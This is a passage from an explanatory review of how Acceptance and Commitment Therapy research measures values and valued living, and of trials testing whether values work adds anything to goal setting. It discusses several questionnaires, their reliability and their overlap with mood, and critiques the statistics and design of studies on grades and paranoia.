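When a client says that they value making a lot of money, the therapist can ask what the money is for. Researchers comparing hundreds of people usually can't, so they rely on questionnaires. Smout, Davies and colleagues (2014), in *Development of the Valuing Questionnaire (VQ)*, looked at more than 60 randomised trials of ACT and found that none included a dedicated measure of valued living, though fourteen measured quality of life or life satisfaction. This is odd for a therapy whose main aim is to help people live by their values, and much of the early evidence for ACT is therefore about other outcomes.

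Researchers first check whether a questionnaire is reliable. One sign is internal consistency, which is how strongly people's answers to the different items correlate. Researchers usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, and generally want at least .7. Another sign is test-retest reliability, which is how similar people's scores are when they answer again later. A reliable questionnaire can still measure something other than what it was meant to measure.

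### Rating areas of life

Wilson and colleagues based the Valued Living Questionnaire on an exercise in the 1999 ACT manual. People rate the importance of ten life domains from 1 to 10. They then go through the list again and rate, on the same scale, how consistent their actions have been with "each value" during the past week. The researcher multiplies the two ratings for each domain and averages the ten results to get a composite score between 1 and 100.

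The second half of the form treats the life domains from the first half as values. A mother who gives parenting a 9 for importance hasn't said how she wants to treat her children, but she then has to judge whether she treated them that way. McLoughlin and Roche object that this doesn't fit ACT's definition of values as qualities of action. People can act patiently or bravely, but "we do not behave parent-ly". The mother may well be rating herself on a quality such as patience, but nobody else can tell from her rating which quality she had in mind.

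The composite causes a separate problem, because very different lives can produce the same score. Suppose three people fill in the form:

| | Importance | Consistency | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 10 in every domain | 4 in every domain | 40 |
| Beth | 5 in every domain | 8 in every domain | 40 |
| Colin | 10 in four domains, 5 in the other six | 10 in three of his four main domains, 7 in the fourth, 1 in the other six | 40 |

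Colin's ratings give three results of 100, one of 70 and six of 5, for an average of 40. Amir cares a great deal about every part of his life and thinks he is falling short in all of them. Beth is fairly relaxed and mostly lives as she means to. Colin has put nearly all his effort into four parts of his life, and a therapist would want to have a different conversation with him than with Amir or Beth, whose own conversations would also differ.

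The score can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose Amir realises in therapy that he can't treat everything as supremely important, and he lowers five of his importance ratings from 10 to 2. He behaves as before and has arguably become clearer about his priorities, but his composite falls from 40 to 24.

Smout and colleagues also point out that people have limited time and that one use of values is to help them divide it, but rating each domain separately doesn't require them to show how they would do that. The Chronic Pain Values Inventory, a similar form with six domains, partly solves this problem with a score that subtracts how successfully people have lived by their values from how important those values are to them. Amir would have a large gap in every domain and Beth would have none.

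The scoring rule also varies. Smout and colleagues describe adding the ten results instead of averaging them, which makes every score ten times as large but doesn't change how people rank. In a draft of their paper, Wilson and colleagues describe averaging only the domains that people rated as maximally important, at least for their second study. If "maximally important" means a rating of 10, Amir would still score 40, but Colin would score 92.5 and Beth would have no score.

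The form's reliability is reasonable for one that takes a few minutes to complete. When 57 students filled it in twice, one or two weeks apart, test-retest reliability was .75. Alpha was .65 the first time and .74 the second, and it was .77 in a larger group of 253 students.

The larger group also gave some puzzling answers. They were 20 years old on average and 97% were single, yet they rated parenting as the most important domain, at 9.46 out of 10. They gave themselves an average of 6.12 for how consistently they had lived by their values as parents that week, a score that is hard to interpret for anyone without children. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have struggled to answer about parts of life in which they weren't doing much.

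They designed the form to help a therapist talk with a client, and they also warn that a client can give every domain a 10 or easily fake a good score. It has remained popular despite these limits. *Development of the Valued Living Questionnaire* (2024), which adapts it for people with brain injuries, describes it as perhaps the most widely recognised measure of its kind.

### Writing the value down

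In the Bull's-Eye Values Survey, the research version of the dartboard exercise, people describe their value in each of four life domains in writing, then mark how closely they have lived by it. The dartboard has seven rings, scored from 7 in the centre to 1 at the outside, so the total runs from 4 to 28. Smout and colleagues report that scores were stable when people repeated the survey, moderately related to satisfaction with life, and only weakly related to depression, anxiety and stress.

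Having people write something down is a clear improvement, because the researcher can see what they were rating. But they may still write a goal. Suppose Dana, the client who wanted a promotion, has been passed over. If she writes "getting promoted" in the quarter for work, she might put her mark in the second ring from the outside and score 2. If she writes "being patient with the new starters", she might score 6 for the same week.

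Now suppose that Dana gets the promotion. She moves her mark for "getting promoted" to the centre and has no obvious reason to move it again, even if she starts shouting at the new starters. She can still rate "being patient with the new starters" every week. The survey therefore measures valued living only if people write values, but the score is calculated the same way whatever they write.

Researchers could deal with this by reading the descriptions before using the scores. Two people could independently apply the completion test to each description, and the researchers could report how often the two agreed. They would also need a rule for outcomes that depend on other people, such as "being respected at work". Checking the classifications of several hundred answers would take a few days and would show whether the written instructions had conveyed what a value is.

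People completing the Personal Values Questionnaire also write down their values in nine domains. They then rate their reasons for holding each value, such as wanting other people's approval or wanting to avoid an unpleasant feeling. They also rate how important the value is, how successfully they have lived by it, how committed they are to it and how much they would like to improve.

Of these questionnaires, this one comes closest to checking whether a value is "freely chosen". Smout and colleagues cite a study of people with cancer in which reported well-being was higher among those who had lived by their values more successfully and lower among those who held values out of guilt or shame. ACT would predict this, although people who already feel low may also be quicker to attribute their behaviour to guilt. The ratings still don't separate values from goals, because Dana can want a promotion,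 which is a goal, entirely for her own reasons.

A simpler approach is to explain the difference between values and goals before people write anything. The instructions in Act Mindfully's *Valued Living Questionnaire*, an adapted worksheet, contrast getting a better job with applying oneself fully at work, and tell people to think about "general life directions" instead of specific goals. In Grand Valley State University's copy, the prompt for family relations begins with what sort of brother or sister the person wants to be, which should lead to an answer about how they behave.

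Unfortunately, the same instructions end by asking what people would like to work towards. Someone who has just read that values are directions might answer "being a more generous sister", but "a house near my sister" is at least as natural an answer. In Linehan's experience, many people in DBT groups don't follow an explanation of what a value is, so a paragraph at the top of a form probably won't be enough for everyone.

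### Values without the word "value"

Smout and colleagues wanted a questionnaire that had no list of domains and that clients could complete every week without knowing anything about ACT. They searched ACT books for the word "value" and tried to turn each sentence containing it into a statement people could rate. Eight people who had written ACT manuals judged how well the statements represented valued living, and four people who didn't know ACT judged how readable they were. After dropping or rewording the weaker ones, Smout and colleagues gave the remaining 70 statements to 630 psychology students, who rated how true each had been of them in the past week.

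The answers fell into two main groups, and Smout and colleagues kept five statements from each. The Progress scale includes "I was proud about how I lived my life" and "I felt like I had a purpose in life". The Obstruction statements describe being on autopilot, giving up easily when plans go wrong, and having difficult thoughts or feelings get in the way. People rate each statement from 0 to 6, so scores on each scale run from 0 to 30. Alpha was .87 for both scales in the half of the student sample that the researchers held back as a check. Among 285 patients at a clinic for anxiety and depression, it was .81 for Progress and .79 for Obstruction.

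The work began with a search for "value", but none of the ten final statements contains the word. One mentions goals: "I worked toward my goals even if I didn't feel motivated to."

This statement makes sense as a measure of committed action, but its wording doesn't limit it to goals that serve a value. A salesman who chases a sales target only to impress his father can truthfully say that he worked towards his goals when he didn't feel motivated, that he made progress in the area he cares about most, and that he felt proud and had a purpose. He may also think that he is getting better at being the kind of person he wants to be. He would score close to 30 for Progress, but an ACT therapist would doubt that he was acting on a value.

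Smout and colleagues compared the Valuing Questionnaire with measures of autonomy, which covers thinking for oneself and resisting social pressure, and mastery, which means coping well with the demands of life. They expected Progress scores to correlate at least as strongly with autonomy as with mastery. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two scores have no straight-line relationship. The correlation was only .36 for autonomy, compared with .66 for mastery. They suggest that the questionnaire may not distinguish people living by their own values from people doing well in ways that others approve of.

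They had tried to prevent this. Some of the original statements were about choosing values regardless of what other people expect, but students seemed to read them as statements about not caring what others think or need. Those statements didn't group with the rest, and none made it into the final version. This was a considerable loss, because free choice is central to ACT's definition. It also shows how hard it is to describe free choice in one line without making it sound selfish.

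The reference to goals matters most when researchers want to know whether working on values adds anything to setting goals. People who have only set goals could raise their Progress scores by working harder towards them. If they then scored the same as people who had also worked on their values, researchers couldn't tell from the scores whether both groups were living by their values or just getting more done.

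The Engaged Living Scale does mention values, in statements such as "I make choices based on my values, even if it is stressful" and "I have values that give my life more meaning". The title of its developers' paper in the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *Values Measures* presents it as a measure of values and committed action. But people have to supply their own meaning for "values". Someone who thinks of wealth as a value can agree that they make choices based on it, and many psychologists outside ACT would say this person had understood the statement correctly.

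Two newer questionnaires measure psychological flexibility as a whole. In the Personalized Psychological Flexibility Index, which Todd Kashdan and colleagues published in 2020, people name a "valued goal" and then answer questions about their feelings and behaviour while pursuing it. The phrase is consistent with ACT, in which a goal can serve a value. But people describe how they pursue the goal and may never mention the value behind it. McLoughlin and Roche add that people's scores could depend on how prominent that goal is in their lives.

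The Multidimensional Psychological Flexibility Inventory has a separate scale for each of ACT's six processes, including values and committed action. Of these questionnaires, it comes closest to ACT's distinction between values and goals, but the two scales measure whether people are in touch with their values and whether they act on them. A person who thinks of a goal, such as "owning my own home", as a value can therefore score highly on both.

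### Living by one's values, or being in a good mood?

People who are enjoying life will probably give positive answers to almost any question about how they are living. A values questionnaire therefore needs discriminant validity, which is evidence that it measures values rather than something else, such as mood.

Scores on the Valuing Questionnaire may partly reflect mood. Among the students, Progress correlated more strongly with positive feelings over the past week (.70) than with the composite from the Valued Living Questionnaire (.48), another measure of valued living. Obstruction had a correlation of .70 with depression. The clinic patients averaged 12.8 for Progress and 18.9 for Obstruction, compared with 17.2 and 12.1 for the students. Smout and colleagues take these differences as a sign that the questionnaire will be useful, but the patients were also severely depressed on average,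 so a mood questionnaire would have separated the two groups as well.

Smout and colleagues have two replies. The first is that mood and valued living ought to go together in ordinary life, because depressed people are likely to do less of what matters to them and may also forget some of what they have done. This is plausible, and a questionnaire on valued living that was unrelated to mood would be suspicious. But it leaves open how much of the connection comes from people's lives and how much from the wording of items like "I was proud about how I lived my life", which is partly a statement about a feeling.

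Their other reply is statistical. They tested whether the Valuing Questionnaire improved predictions based on the students' psychological inflexibility, positive and negative feelings, and scores on the Valued Living Questionnaire. Adding the Valuing Questionnaire explained a further 3% of the variation in depression, 4% in life satisfaction and 9% in purpose in life. It did not significantly improve predictions of autonomy or stress.

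This is fair evidence that the Valuing Questionnaire measures something besides mood, though the strongest of these figures overstates the case. One of the five Progress statements is "I felt like I had a purpose in life", so we should expect Progress to help predict purpose in life. A better test would follow people over time, and Smout and colleagues say that researchers still need to show that the scores can change at least partly independently of mood. For example, a bereaved man who goes on being kind to his grieving children may still be living by his values, in which case his Progress score should fall less than his mood does.

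The Valued Living Questionnaire overlaps less with mood. In Wilson and colleagues' larger study, the composite correlated −.26 with depression and .27 with vitality. Its correlation with experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unwanted thoughts and feelings, was only −.14, weaker than expected under ACT's theory. The figures may be low because mood has relatively little effect on the composite, or because the composite doesn't measure anything very precisely. Wilson and colleagues point out that their students were mostly healthy and gave similar answers, which tends to shrink correlations.

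Researchers can also interpret the same correlation in opposite ways. The Valuing Questionnaire is more closely related to well-being than the Valued Living Questionnaire is, and Smout and colleagues count this in its favour. If living by one's values produces well-being, a good measure of it should correlate with well-being. But a questionnaire that merely measured well-being under another name would correlate with it even more strongly. Correlations from a single occasion can't settle which explanation is right.

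The same dispute has gone furthest over the Acceptance and Action Questionnaire (AAQ). Its seven-item second version, the AAQ-II, is the usual measure of psychological flexibility, and researchers have cited the two versions more than 6,500 times in total. McLoughlin and Roche report several studies suggesting that the AAQ-II may mostly measure distress or a general tendency towards negative emotion. They propose rereading any paper that used it with "distress" in place of "psychological flexibility". A finding that distress is related to exercise habits would still be informative, unlike a finding that it is related to negative emotion.

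*A Review of AAQ Variants and Other Context-Specific Measures of Psychological Flexibility* covers 28 specialised versions for particular problems. It reports that only 43% had published test-retest figures and that researchers had done little to test discriminant validity. The existing results on discriminant validity were mixed. The versions for brain injury and epilepsy correlated highly with depression and anxiety, but a version for social anxiety and one for parents did not. The reviewers still recommend the AAQ-II in many situations because it is short and widely used, preferably alongside a version for the problem in question.

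The two newer measures of flexibility show that questions about flexibility can be more than questions about distress. McLoughlin and Roche describe an analysis in which the AAQ-II grouped with anxiety and depression, while the scales of the Multidimensional Psychological Flexibility Inventory formed a separate group. The correlation between the two groups was −.57, so more flexible people tended to be less distressed, but flexibility and distress weren't the same thing. McLoughlin and Roche are also satisfied that the Personalized Psychological Flexibility Index measures something distinct from negative emotion. Whether these measures can distinguish values from goals remains an open question.

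### What the reviewers recommend

Two groups of reviewers compared the values questionnaires in 2019. Reilly, Ritzert and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review of values measures in acceptance and commitment therapy research*, found 65 articles and eight validated scales. They judged the scales on whether the content was appropriate, whether the items held together, and whether the scores related to other measures as expected. The Valuing Questionnaire, the Engaged Living Scale and the Valued Living Scale had the strongest support. (The Valued Living Scale is a different instrument from the Valued Living Questionnaire, despite the name.)

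The other review took in more instruments and more kinds of evidence. Barrett, O’Connor and McHugh (2019), in *A Systematic Review of Values-Based Psychometric Tools Within Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, assessed 17 measures with guidance from COSMIN, a set of international standards for judging health questionnaires. They looked at test-retest reliability and discriminant validity as well as the qualities that Reilly and colleagues had considered. Six measures came out best:

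- the Valuing Questionnaire
- the Engaged Living Scale
- the Valued Living Questionnaire
- the Bull's-Eye Values Survey
- the Multidimensional Psychological Flexibility Inventory
- a version of the AAQ for obsessions and compulsions

Both groups therefore recommend the Valuing Questionnaire and the Engaged Living Scale. This advice is useful for a researcher who needs a short, reliable measure of whether people feel they are living well by their own standards, but less useful for telling values from goals. The salesman's answers would be consistent with each other, would probably be similar two weeks later, and would relate to life satisfaction in the expected way. A questionnaire can pass all those tests without distinguishing him from someone acting on a value.

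The list from Barrett and colleagues also shows how little researchers agree about what to measure. People rate life domains on one form, descriptions they wrote themselves on another, and general statements about the past week on a third. Reilly and colleagues advise researchers to consider how each measure defines values. A trial may find an improvement on one form but not on another, and the difference could come from how the forms define values rather than from the treatment.

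### Knowing what one values

Many of the questionnaires are also weak because they mix value clarity with valued action. Two clients could have the same low score on the Engaged Living Scale for different reasons. One, Priya, has never worked out what matters to her and drifts from one thing to the next. The other, Joe, knows that he values being honest with his family but is too frightened to tell them he has lost his job. A values clarification exercise might help Priya, but Joe needs help with his fear, and another hour on what he values could make him feel worse.

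Smout and colleagues had hoped to measure clarity separately. Some of their statements about it grouped together, but these were little more than one statement repeated, so the researchers dropped them. They argue that the Progress scale covers clarity indirectly, because people would find it hard to report progress towards their values without knowing what those were. This would be more convincing if the scale's statements mentioned values. Priya could be proud of how she had lived that week without knowing clearly what she was aiming for.

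They also suggest that clarity may matter less if people construct their values, as recent definitions hold, rather than discover them. But people who construct their values can still differ in how well they can say what those values are, and a therapist planning next week's homework would want to know how well a client can do this.

McLoughlin has since helped to develop a questionnaire for this purpose. In *Development and preliminary validation of the Value Clarity Questionnaire*, McLoughlin, Stapleton and colleagues (2023) reduced 35 statements to seven, using answers from 506 adults recruited online. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so scores run from 7 to 35. One statement is "I have a clear idea of what personal qualities are important to me". Because it refers to personal qualities, it is closer to ACT's definition than anything in the Valuing Questionnaire.

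Alpha was .73 among the adults and between .81 and .86 among boys at a British secondary school, 102 of whom answered three times. Their first scores correlated at .61 with their scores one month later and at .68 with their scores after two months. Average clarity didn't change significantly, but individual boys' scores rose and fell a fair amount, perhaps because the boys were about 14 and still working out what sort of people they wanted to be. *A multi-study paper on the development and validation of the Value Clarity Questionnaire* (McLoughlin, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) added a sample of 491 adults chosen to represent the UK population, and the seven statements again formed a single scale.

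McLoughlin and colleagues checked whether their statements were measuring something else by analysing them together with those from other questionnaires. The clarity statements formed one group, separate from negative emotion and from the desire for approval. Of the nine statements in the short version of the Engaged Living Scale, some went with clarity, some with being active, and some partly with negative emotion. This supports the complaint that the scale combines several things, and casts some doubt on the two 2019 reviews' recommendation of it.

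In the same analysis, four of the nine Engaged Living statements fitted best with the new questionnaire's clarity statements, so the older scale was already measuring some of the same thing. McLoughlin and colleagues report that clarity explained a further 12.4% of the differences in engaged living after they allowed for negative emotion and activity, but some of that figure probably reflects the overlap between the two questionnaires.

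Their result for assertiveness has a similar problem. Clarity explained 14.6% of the differences in assertiveness beyond what anxiety and the desire for approval explained, and they suggest that people may fail to assert themselves because they aren't clear about their values. But one of the seven clarity statements is about preferring to face criticism for expressing one's values rather than keep quiet, and people who agree with it are already describing themselves as assertive. Another is about being able to stop behaviour that gets in the way of being one's best self, which sounds more like valued action than clarity. Joe, who knows his values but can't act on them, would lose points on both.

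The evidence from the schoolboys is more persuasive because it involved predicting later well-being. Boys with clearer values had greater well-being one and two months later, even after the researchers allowed for their initial well-being. The extra contribution was small, about 4% each time. A third factor, such as a settled home, could still have led to both clearer values and rising well-being.

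Researchers can now use the Value Clarity Questionnaire to test whether a card sort or an imagined eulogy leaves people feeling clearer about their values. However, it measures how clear people believe they are. Someone who is certain that they want to be rich can agree that they know what matters to them and can explain it to others. A researcher would still have to ask them to write down what matters to them to find out whether it is a value or a goal.

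### Saying and doing

Nearly all these questionnaires depend on people judging their own conduct. McLoughlin and Roche think this is a poor way to measure valued action, because people's reports about themselves often don't match how they behave. It is also a strange choice for a therapy that comes from behaviour analysis, where direct observation is the usual standard. They would infer that someone cares about the environment from what that person has done for it. They praise ACT trials that measured blood sugar in people with diabetes or recorded whether patients went back into hospital.

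Those are better outcomes than a number circled on a questionnaire, but they don't measure valued action either. Good blood sugar shows that a patient's diabetes is under control, but not whether she was caring for her body, pleasing her doctor or taking a new drug that caused most of the improvement. An observer can't recognise valued action without knowing what the person values, so some form of self-report is hard to avoid.

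Wilson and colleagues suggest combining the two. People would name the domains that matter most to them and record how often, or for how long, they did something related to each. A father could record how many evenings he spent with his children. Such a record would be harder to exaggerate than a general rating, but three evenings spent looking at his phone would count the same as three spent listening. His children could probably tell a researcher the difference, and it seems worth trying to ask the people affected by how someone acts on a value.

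McLoughlin and Roche suggest that rating the importance of life domains could also change what people value, so the Valued Living Questionnaire may work more as a clarification exercise than as a measure. They offer no experimental evidence, but Wilson and colleagues had noticed something similar with clients. Many rated their values quite highly at the start of treatment. Their ratings fell as they saw how far they were from living by those values, then rose again as they improved.

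If that pattern is common, researchers could easily misread a trial. A client who scores 70 at the start, 45 halfway through and 70 at the end has apparently gained nothing, although the last 70 may reflect a much more honest look at their life than the first. If the trial took its final measurement at the halfway point, the therapy would look harmful. Researchers could check by asking clients at the end to rate their first week again, knowing what they know now. Memory would affect the answers, but a client who lowered that first 70 to 40 would give researchers good reason to doubt the original score.

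## Does working on values add anything to setting goals?

Even a trial with good questionnaires can mislead through its choice of comparison group. Suppose a university asks half its new students, chosen at random, to write about what they value and then set a goal for the term. If they do better than the other half, who did nothing, the university knows that the exercise as a whole is worth running, but not whether writing about values helped, because setting a goal might have been enough.

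To find out what working on values adds to setting goals, researchers need to compare people who do both with people who only set goals. Ideally the two groups would otherwise be alike, but this is hard to arrange. The values group usually spends longer on the exercise, and writing about something one cares about can be a pleasure in itself. Some people who only set a goal will also pick one that serves a value without being told to, which makes the groups more alike than the researchers intended.

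Many trials of values work don't compare it with goal setting alone. The Korsa trial, for instance, used only a waiting list as its control. The few studies that do make this comparison have conflicting results.

### Grades

When Chase and colleagues began their study, some goal-setting programmes included work on values, but nobody had tested whether that part made a difference. They recruited psychology majors in their second year or later and randomly assigned them to goal-setting training, goal-setting plus values training, or a waiting list. Both kinds of training were online and consisted of video clips, text and questions on the material.

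*A Systematic Review of Values Interventions in Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* (Rahal and Gon, 2020) describes a study of 132 students in which the programme lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The values part used examples to explain what values are and are not, especially how they differ from goals. Students then thought about their academic values and chose what was important to them as students.

The grades of students who had done both kinds of training improved significantly over the next semester. Students who had only set goals did no better than the waiting list. Rahal and Gon call the combined group's gain over the waiting list "medium", which by the usual convention is about half a standard deviation. That would put the average student in the combined group ahead of roughly 69% of the waiting list. This is a remarkably large gain for 45 minutes at a computer, and slightly hard to believe.

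The study's great strength is that it used grades. A student who has just spent an evening on values may feel obliged to report a more meaningful life on a questionnaire, but she can't give herself a better grade.

Its main weakness is that these results compare each trained group with the waiting list rather than with the other trained group. Suppose the combined group gained 0.3 of a grade point and the goals-only group gained 0.2. With about 44 students in each group, the larger gain could easily be statistically significant and the smaller one not, even though the 0.1 difference between them could be due to chance. The result would be much stronger if the combined group had also beaten the goals-only group directly. Steven Hayes, ACT's founder, was one of the researchers, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

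Chase and colleagues also used anonymous university records to compare their volunteers with psychology majors who hadn't answered the invitation. Students weren't randomly assigned to this group, and those who ignore such an invitation may be less keen on their studies or busier, either of which could affect their grades. The waiting list is the better comparison because those students had volunteered too.

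Other research on goal-setting and grades is mixed. In *Setting, Elaborating, and Reflecting on Personal Goals Improves Academic Performance*, Morisano, Hirsh and colleagues tested an intensive online writing programme with 85 students who were struggling academically, and it raised their grades. Researchers at a large Canadian university randomly assigned about 1,400 first-year students to one of two online goal-setting exercises or a control task, and offered half of the goal-setters reminders by email or text message. They found no effect on grades, course credits or whether students stayed for a second year, though the trial was large enough to detect quite a small effect on grades.

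The Canadian result makes it easier to believe that goal-setting alone did nothing for the students in Chase and colleagues' study. It should also make readers cautious about the rest of that study, which found a gain in grades among 132 psychology majors. The Canadian researchers chose their two exercises because earlier findings looked promising in the same way.

The programme tested by Morisano and colleagues may have worked because students elaborated and reflected on their goals as well as setting them. Someone who spends long enough reflecting on why she wants to pass chemistry may end up writing about the sort of doctor she hopes to be. A long goal exercise can therefore include much of what counts as values work in ACT.

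### The students who left

In a master's thesis, *The relative effects of goal-setting, values plus goal-setting, and information provision*, Kaye (2016) tested the same combination with new university students. At the start of their first term, 168 first-year students did a single online session. They were randomly assigned to set goals, to work on values and set goals, or to learn about the university's resources, which is the usual help for new students.

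By the end of term, both goal-setting groups were less well adjusted to college than at the start and had more psychological symptoms. The students who received information changed little. The groups didn't differ in quality of life or in how many students stayed on.

Kaye notes that first-year students often get worse over their first term anyway, and that practical information may have protected them from this. The trial had no group that received nothing, so it can't show whether the goal exercises did harm or merely failed to help. Either way, it gives no sign that adding values made goal-setting work better.

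Kaye also measured temporal discounting, the tendency to care less about a consequence the later it comes. In the behavioural theory behind ACT, putting a value into words is supposed to make distant consequences matter today, so values work should reduce discounting if it has any effect. It didn't reduce discounting or improve self-control, although one online session may be too little to change either.

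Almost half of the students in the values group withdrew. This makes the group's results hard to interpret, since those who stayed are unlikely to be typical of everyone who began. They may have been the most conscientious, which would make the exercise look better than it was, or the most worried, which would make it look worse. The withdrawals also matter because an exercise can't do much for people who abandon it. Students' written comments suggested that many found the values exercise less appealing than the information session.

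One possible reason is timing, since students who are still settling in at university may not want to spend an evening on what matters most in life. The psychology majors in Chase and colleagues' study had been at university for at least a year and, given their choice of subject, were probably interested in personal reflection. Kaye suggests trying the exercise with older students or with people looking for treatment, in person and over several sessions.

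### Paranoia

The most detailed comparison of values and goals comes from Royal Holloway, University of London, where researchers have studied paranoia in people who aren't psychiatric patients. Paranoia here means believing that other people intend to harm you. In milder forms it is fairly common, especially among students, and it often goes with low self-esteem. The researchers thought focusing on an important value might steady people's view of themselves and make them less suspicious as a result.

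Evans, Ellett and colleagues (2019), in *Immediate and short term effects of values-based interventions on paranoia*, randomly assigned 171 adults, most of them students, to three groups of 57. Everyone began with a card sort of 58 values. Two groups then wrote for up to ten minutes about their most important value, why it mattered and a time when it had made them feel good about themselves, much as people do in self-affirmation. One of these groups went on to set a goal that served the value and to work on it for two weeks. The control group wrote about their least important value from somebody else's point of view. (Nearly half of them chose power.)

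The three groups didn't differ significantly straight after the exercise. Two weeks later, people who had set a goal were about a third of a standard deviation less paranoid than both those who had only written about a value (d = .34) and the control group (d = .31). Those who had only written about a value were no better off than the control group.

So goals added something to values, but Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their trial couldn't show whether values add anything to goals. No group set goals alone, so the goals might have produced the entire effect.

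The benefit of adding a goal was largest among people with low self-esteem, whose paranoia scores were 3.65 points lower on a 7-to-42 scale if they had set one. (In their discussion, Evans and colleagues report this as "3.65 times greater" paranoia without a goal, which must be a slip.) They suggest that reflecting on a value without setting a goal may make vulnerable people more paranoid. Bunting had a similar worry about the values session at the counselling centre. But the difference was between the two values groups, so the goal could have reduced paranoia without the writing having increased it.

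Among people who set a goal, paranoia fell both in the 34 who said they had completed it and in the 17 who said they hadn't, with no detectable difference between the groups. Setting a goal may have led people to act on the value in other ways, or given them a sense of progress that didn't depend on finishing. But with only 17 people in one group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

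Davies, Ellett and Kingston (2021), in *A Randomised Comparison of Values and Goals, Versus Goals Only and Control*, then added the missing group. They screened 298 people and kept the 93 who scored at least 53 on a paranoia questionnaire that runs from 20 to 100. Most were female students, and the average age was 21. The exercises took about half an hour and were done entirely online.

One group did the card sort, wrote for ten minutes about a very important value, and set a goal to match it using Harris's version of SMART. For example, someone who chose kindness planned to ring a grandparent, sister or friend every day for at least five minutes. A second group went straight to setting a SMART goal, and the control group again wrote about their least important value. These are the average paranoia scores before the exercise and two weeks later:

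| | Before | Two weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and goals | 24.28 | 18.39 | −5.89 |
| Goals only | 23.48 | 21.01 | −2.47 |
| Control | 23.28 | 22.18 | −1.10 |

The group that worked on values and goals improved more than twice as much as the group that only set goals. After adjusting for starting scores, the values group was clearly less paranoid than the control group (p = .002). The comparison with the goals-only group gave p = .038, which missed the stricter threshold of .01 that Davies and colleagues had set because they were making several comparisons. By that standard, the study found no significant evidence that working on values added anything to setting goals.

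Values may still have added something. Group membership accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation in later paranoia that starting scores left unexplained (partial eta squared = .072). That would be a worthwhile benefit from ten minutes of writing and a card sort. Davies and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium to large effect, so a smaller one could easily fall short of their threshold for statistical significance.

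The .038 result also deserves a little less trust than its face value suggests. About 30% of the participants never filled in the second questionnaire. For the main analysis, Davies and colleagues estimated each missing score ten times and used the average. Treating averaged estimates as real answers tends to make a finding look more certain than it is. When they analysed only the 65 people who completed everything, the comparison between values plus goals and goals alone gave p = .195, and even the comparison with the control group did not meet the .01 threshold.

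The group sizes in the paper don't agree either. The abstract lists 30 people in the values group, 32 in the goals group and 32 in the control group, for a total of 94. The flow diagram lists 32, 29 and 32, which gives the right total of 93 and fits the statistics for the comparisons between groups. This is probably an error in the abstract, and it doesn't change the results.

### Whose goals were they?

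People in the goals-only group might have chosen goals that served their values anyway. To check, Davies and colleagues gave this group the card sort at the end of the study and asked how well their goal had matched their top value, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The average was 3.27, and the researchers concluded that these goals didn't fit people's values.

If that is right, it is one of the more useful findings in this literature, because it would mean that people who are only told to set a goal often pick one that has little to do with what they care about most. A therapist who skips values would then have good reason to worry.

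The figure is less clear than it looks, though, because people's answers varied widely. The standard deviation was 3.78 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is larger than the average. Many answers were near the bottom of the scale and some were well up it. A number of people in the goals-only group probably did set goals that served their top value, so the comparison between the groups may understate what values work can do.

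A goal can also serve a value that isn't at the top of the list. Someone whose first choice is kindness might have set the goal of finishing an essay and given it a 2, even though it served her love of learning. Davies and colleagues describe this rating only for the goals-only group. People who had worked on values would presumably have given higher scores, but some might not have. One person who chose authenticity set the goal of doing more things that they enjoyed and that benefited them, which is broad enough to match many of the cards.

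In both goal-setting groups, 61% of people said they had completed their goals. ACT holds that a value makes the actions that serve it more rewarding, so people whose goals came from their values should have been more likely to complete them. The comparison is rough, because each person answered only yes or no and the two groups may have set goals of different difficulty. Ringing somebody every day for a fortnight, for example, is harder than handing in one form. Still, if values work reduced paranoia in this trial, it doesn't seem to have done so by getting more people to complete their goals.

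The values work may have helped through its writing exercise, in which participants spent ten minutes recalling a time when they had felt good about themselves. The goals-only group had no similar exercise. Evans and colleagues had found that this kind of writing on its own made no difference after two weeks, which counts against this explanation. But their participants were much less paranoid to begin with, so the result may not apply to this group.

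To settle this, researchers would need a single trial with four groups: values only, goals only, both and neither. Evans and colleagues left out the group with only goals, and Davies and colleagues left out the group with only values. The next trial in this line of research included fewer of these groups. Parker and Kingston (2021), in *Evaluating a Values-Based Intervention for Adolescence with High Nonclinical Paranoia*, tested the half-hour exercise in schools with 90 adolescents, but compared values plus goals only with an active control.

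### Bigger trials, blunter comparisons

Larger trials of ACT's components usually treat values and goals as one component. In *A randomized dismantling trial of the open and engaged components*, Levin, Krafft and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 181 distressed students to one of three ACT websites or a waiting list. One website taught acceptance and defusion, another covered values and committed action, and the third combined all four in the same number of sessions.

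Symptoms improved more on all three websites than on the waiting list. The two websites that included values and committed action also improved positive mental health, and more of their users than people on the waiting list made a reliable improvement in symptoms. The website with only acceptance and defusion did neither. This suggests that the values and goals part of ACT is worth having. But committed action includes setting goals, so nobody in the trial worked on values or goals alone. The study by Villatte and colleagues, which compared the same two halves of ACT in face-to-face therapy, has the same limitation.

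Some laboratory studies add values to a technique other than goal setting. Rahal and Gon describe one with 99 students, in which those who combined acceptance with a values exercise kept a hand in icy water longer than those who used acceptance alone. In the exercise, a student who valued family imagined swimming through ice-cold water to rescue a relative. But the rescue is a goal, like reaching the far side of the swamp in the experiment by Sierra and colleagues.

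*The well-being and ill-being impacts of values clarification* (Napier and Mangat, 2026) reviews 50 randomised trials with 12,634 participants. People who had chosen and reflected on their values tended to report more positive feelings, closer relationships, more meaning and more valued living than people in control groups. Life satisfaction, self-esteem, anxiety and depression were the least likely to improve. The benefits to well-being were more consistent when the exercise also encouraged people to act on their values or set goals that matched them.

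The last of these findings is consistent with Evans and colleagues' view that people should do something with a value once they have found it. Like their trial, it concerns what goals add to values. It also comes from comparing different trials, and those in which researchers ask people to act may differ from the others in other ways, such as lasting longer or attracting people who are readier to change. Napier and Mangat rate most of the studies as low to moderate in quality.

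Rahal and Gon reviewed fewer studies (23, though their abstract gives 17) and reached a more favourable conclusion, that values work had the desired effect in all of them. This seems generous, since in one study a web programme on values and goals slightly increased how far students lived by their values but produced no significant change in their well-being. In the studies with patients, therapists had generally delivered all of ACT, so improvements can't be credited to values work alone.

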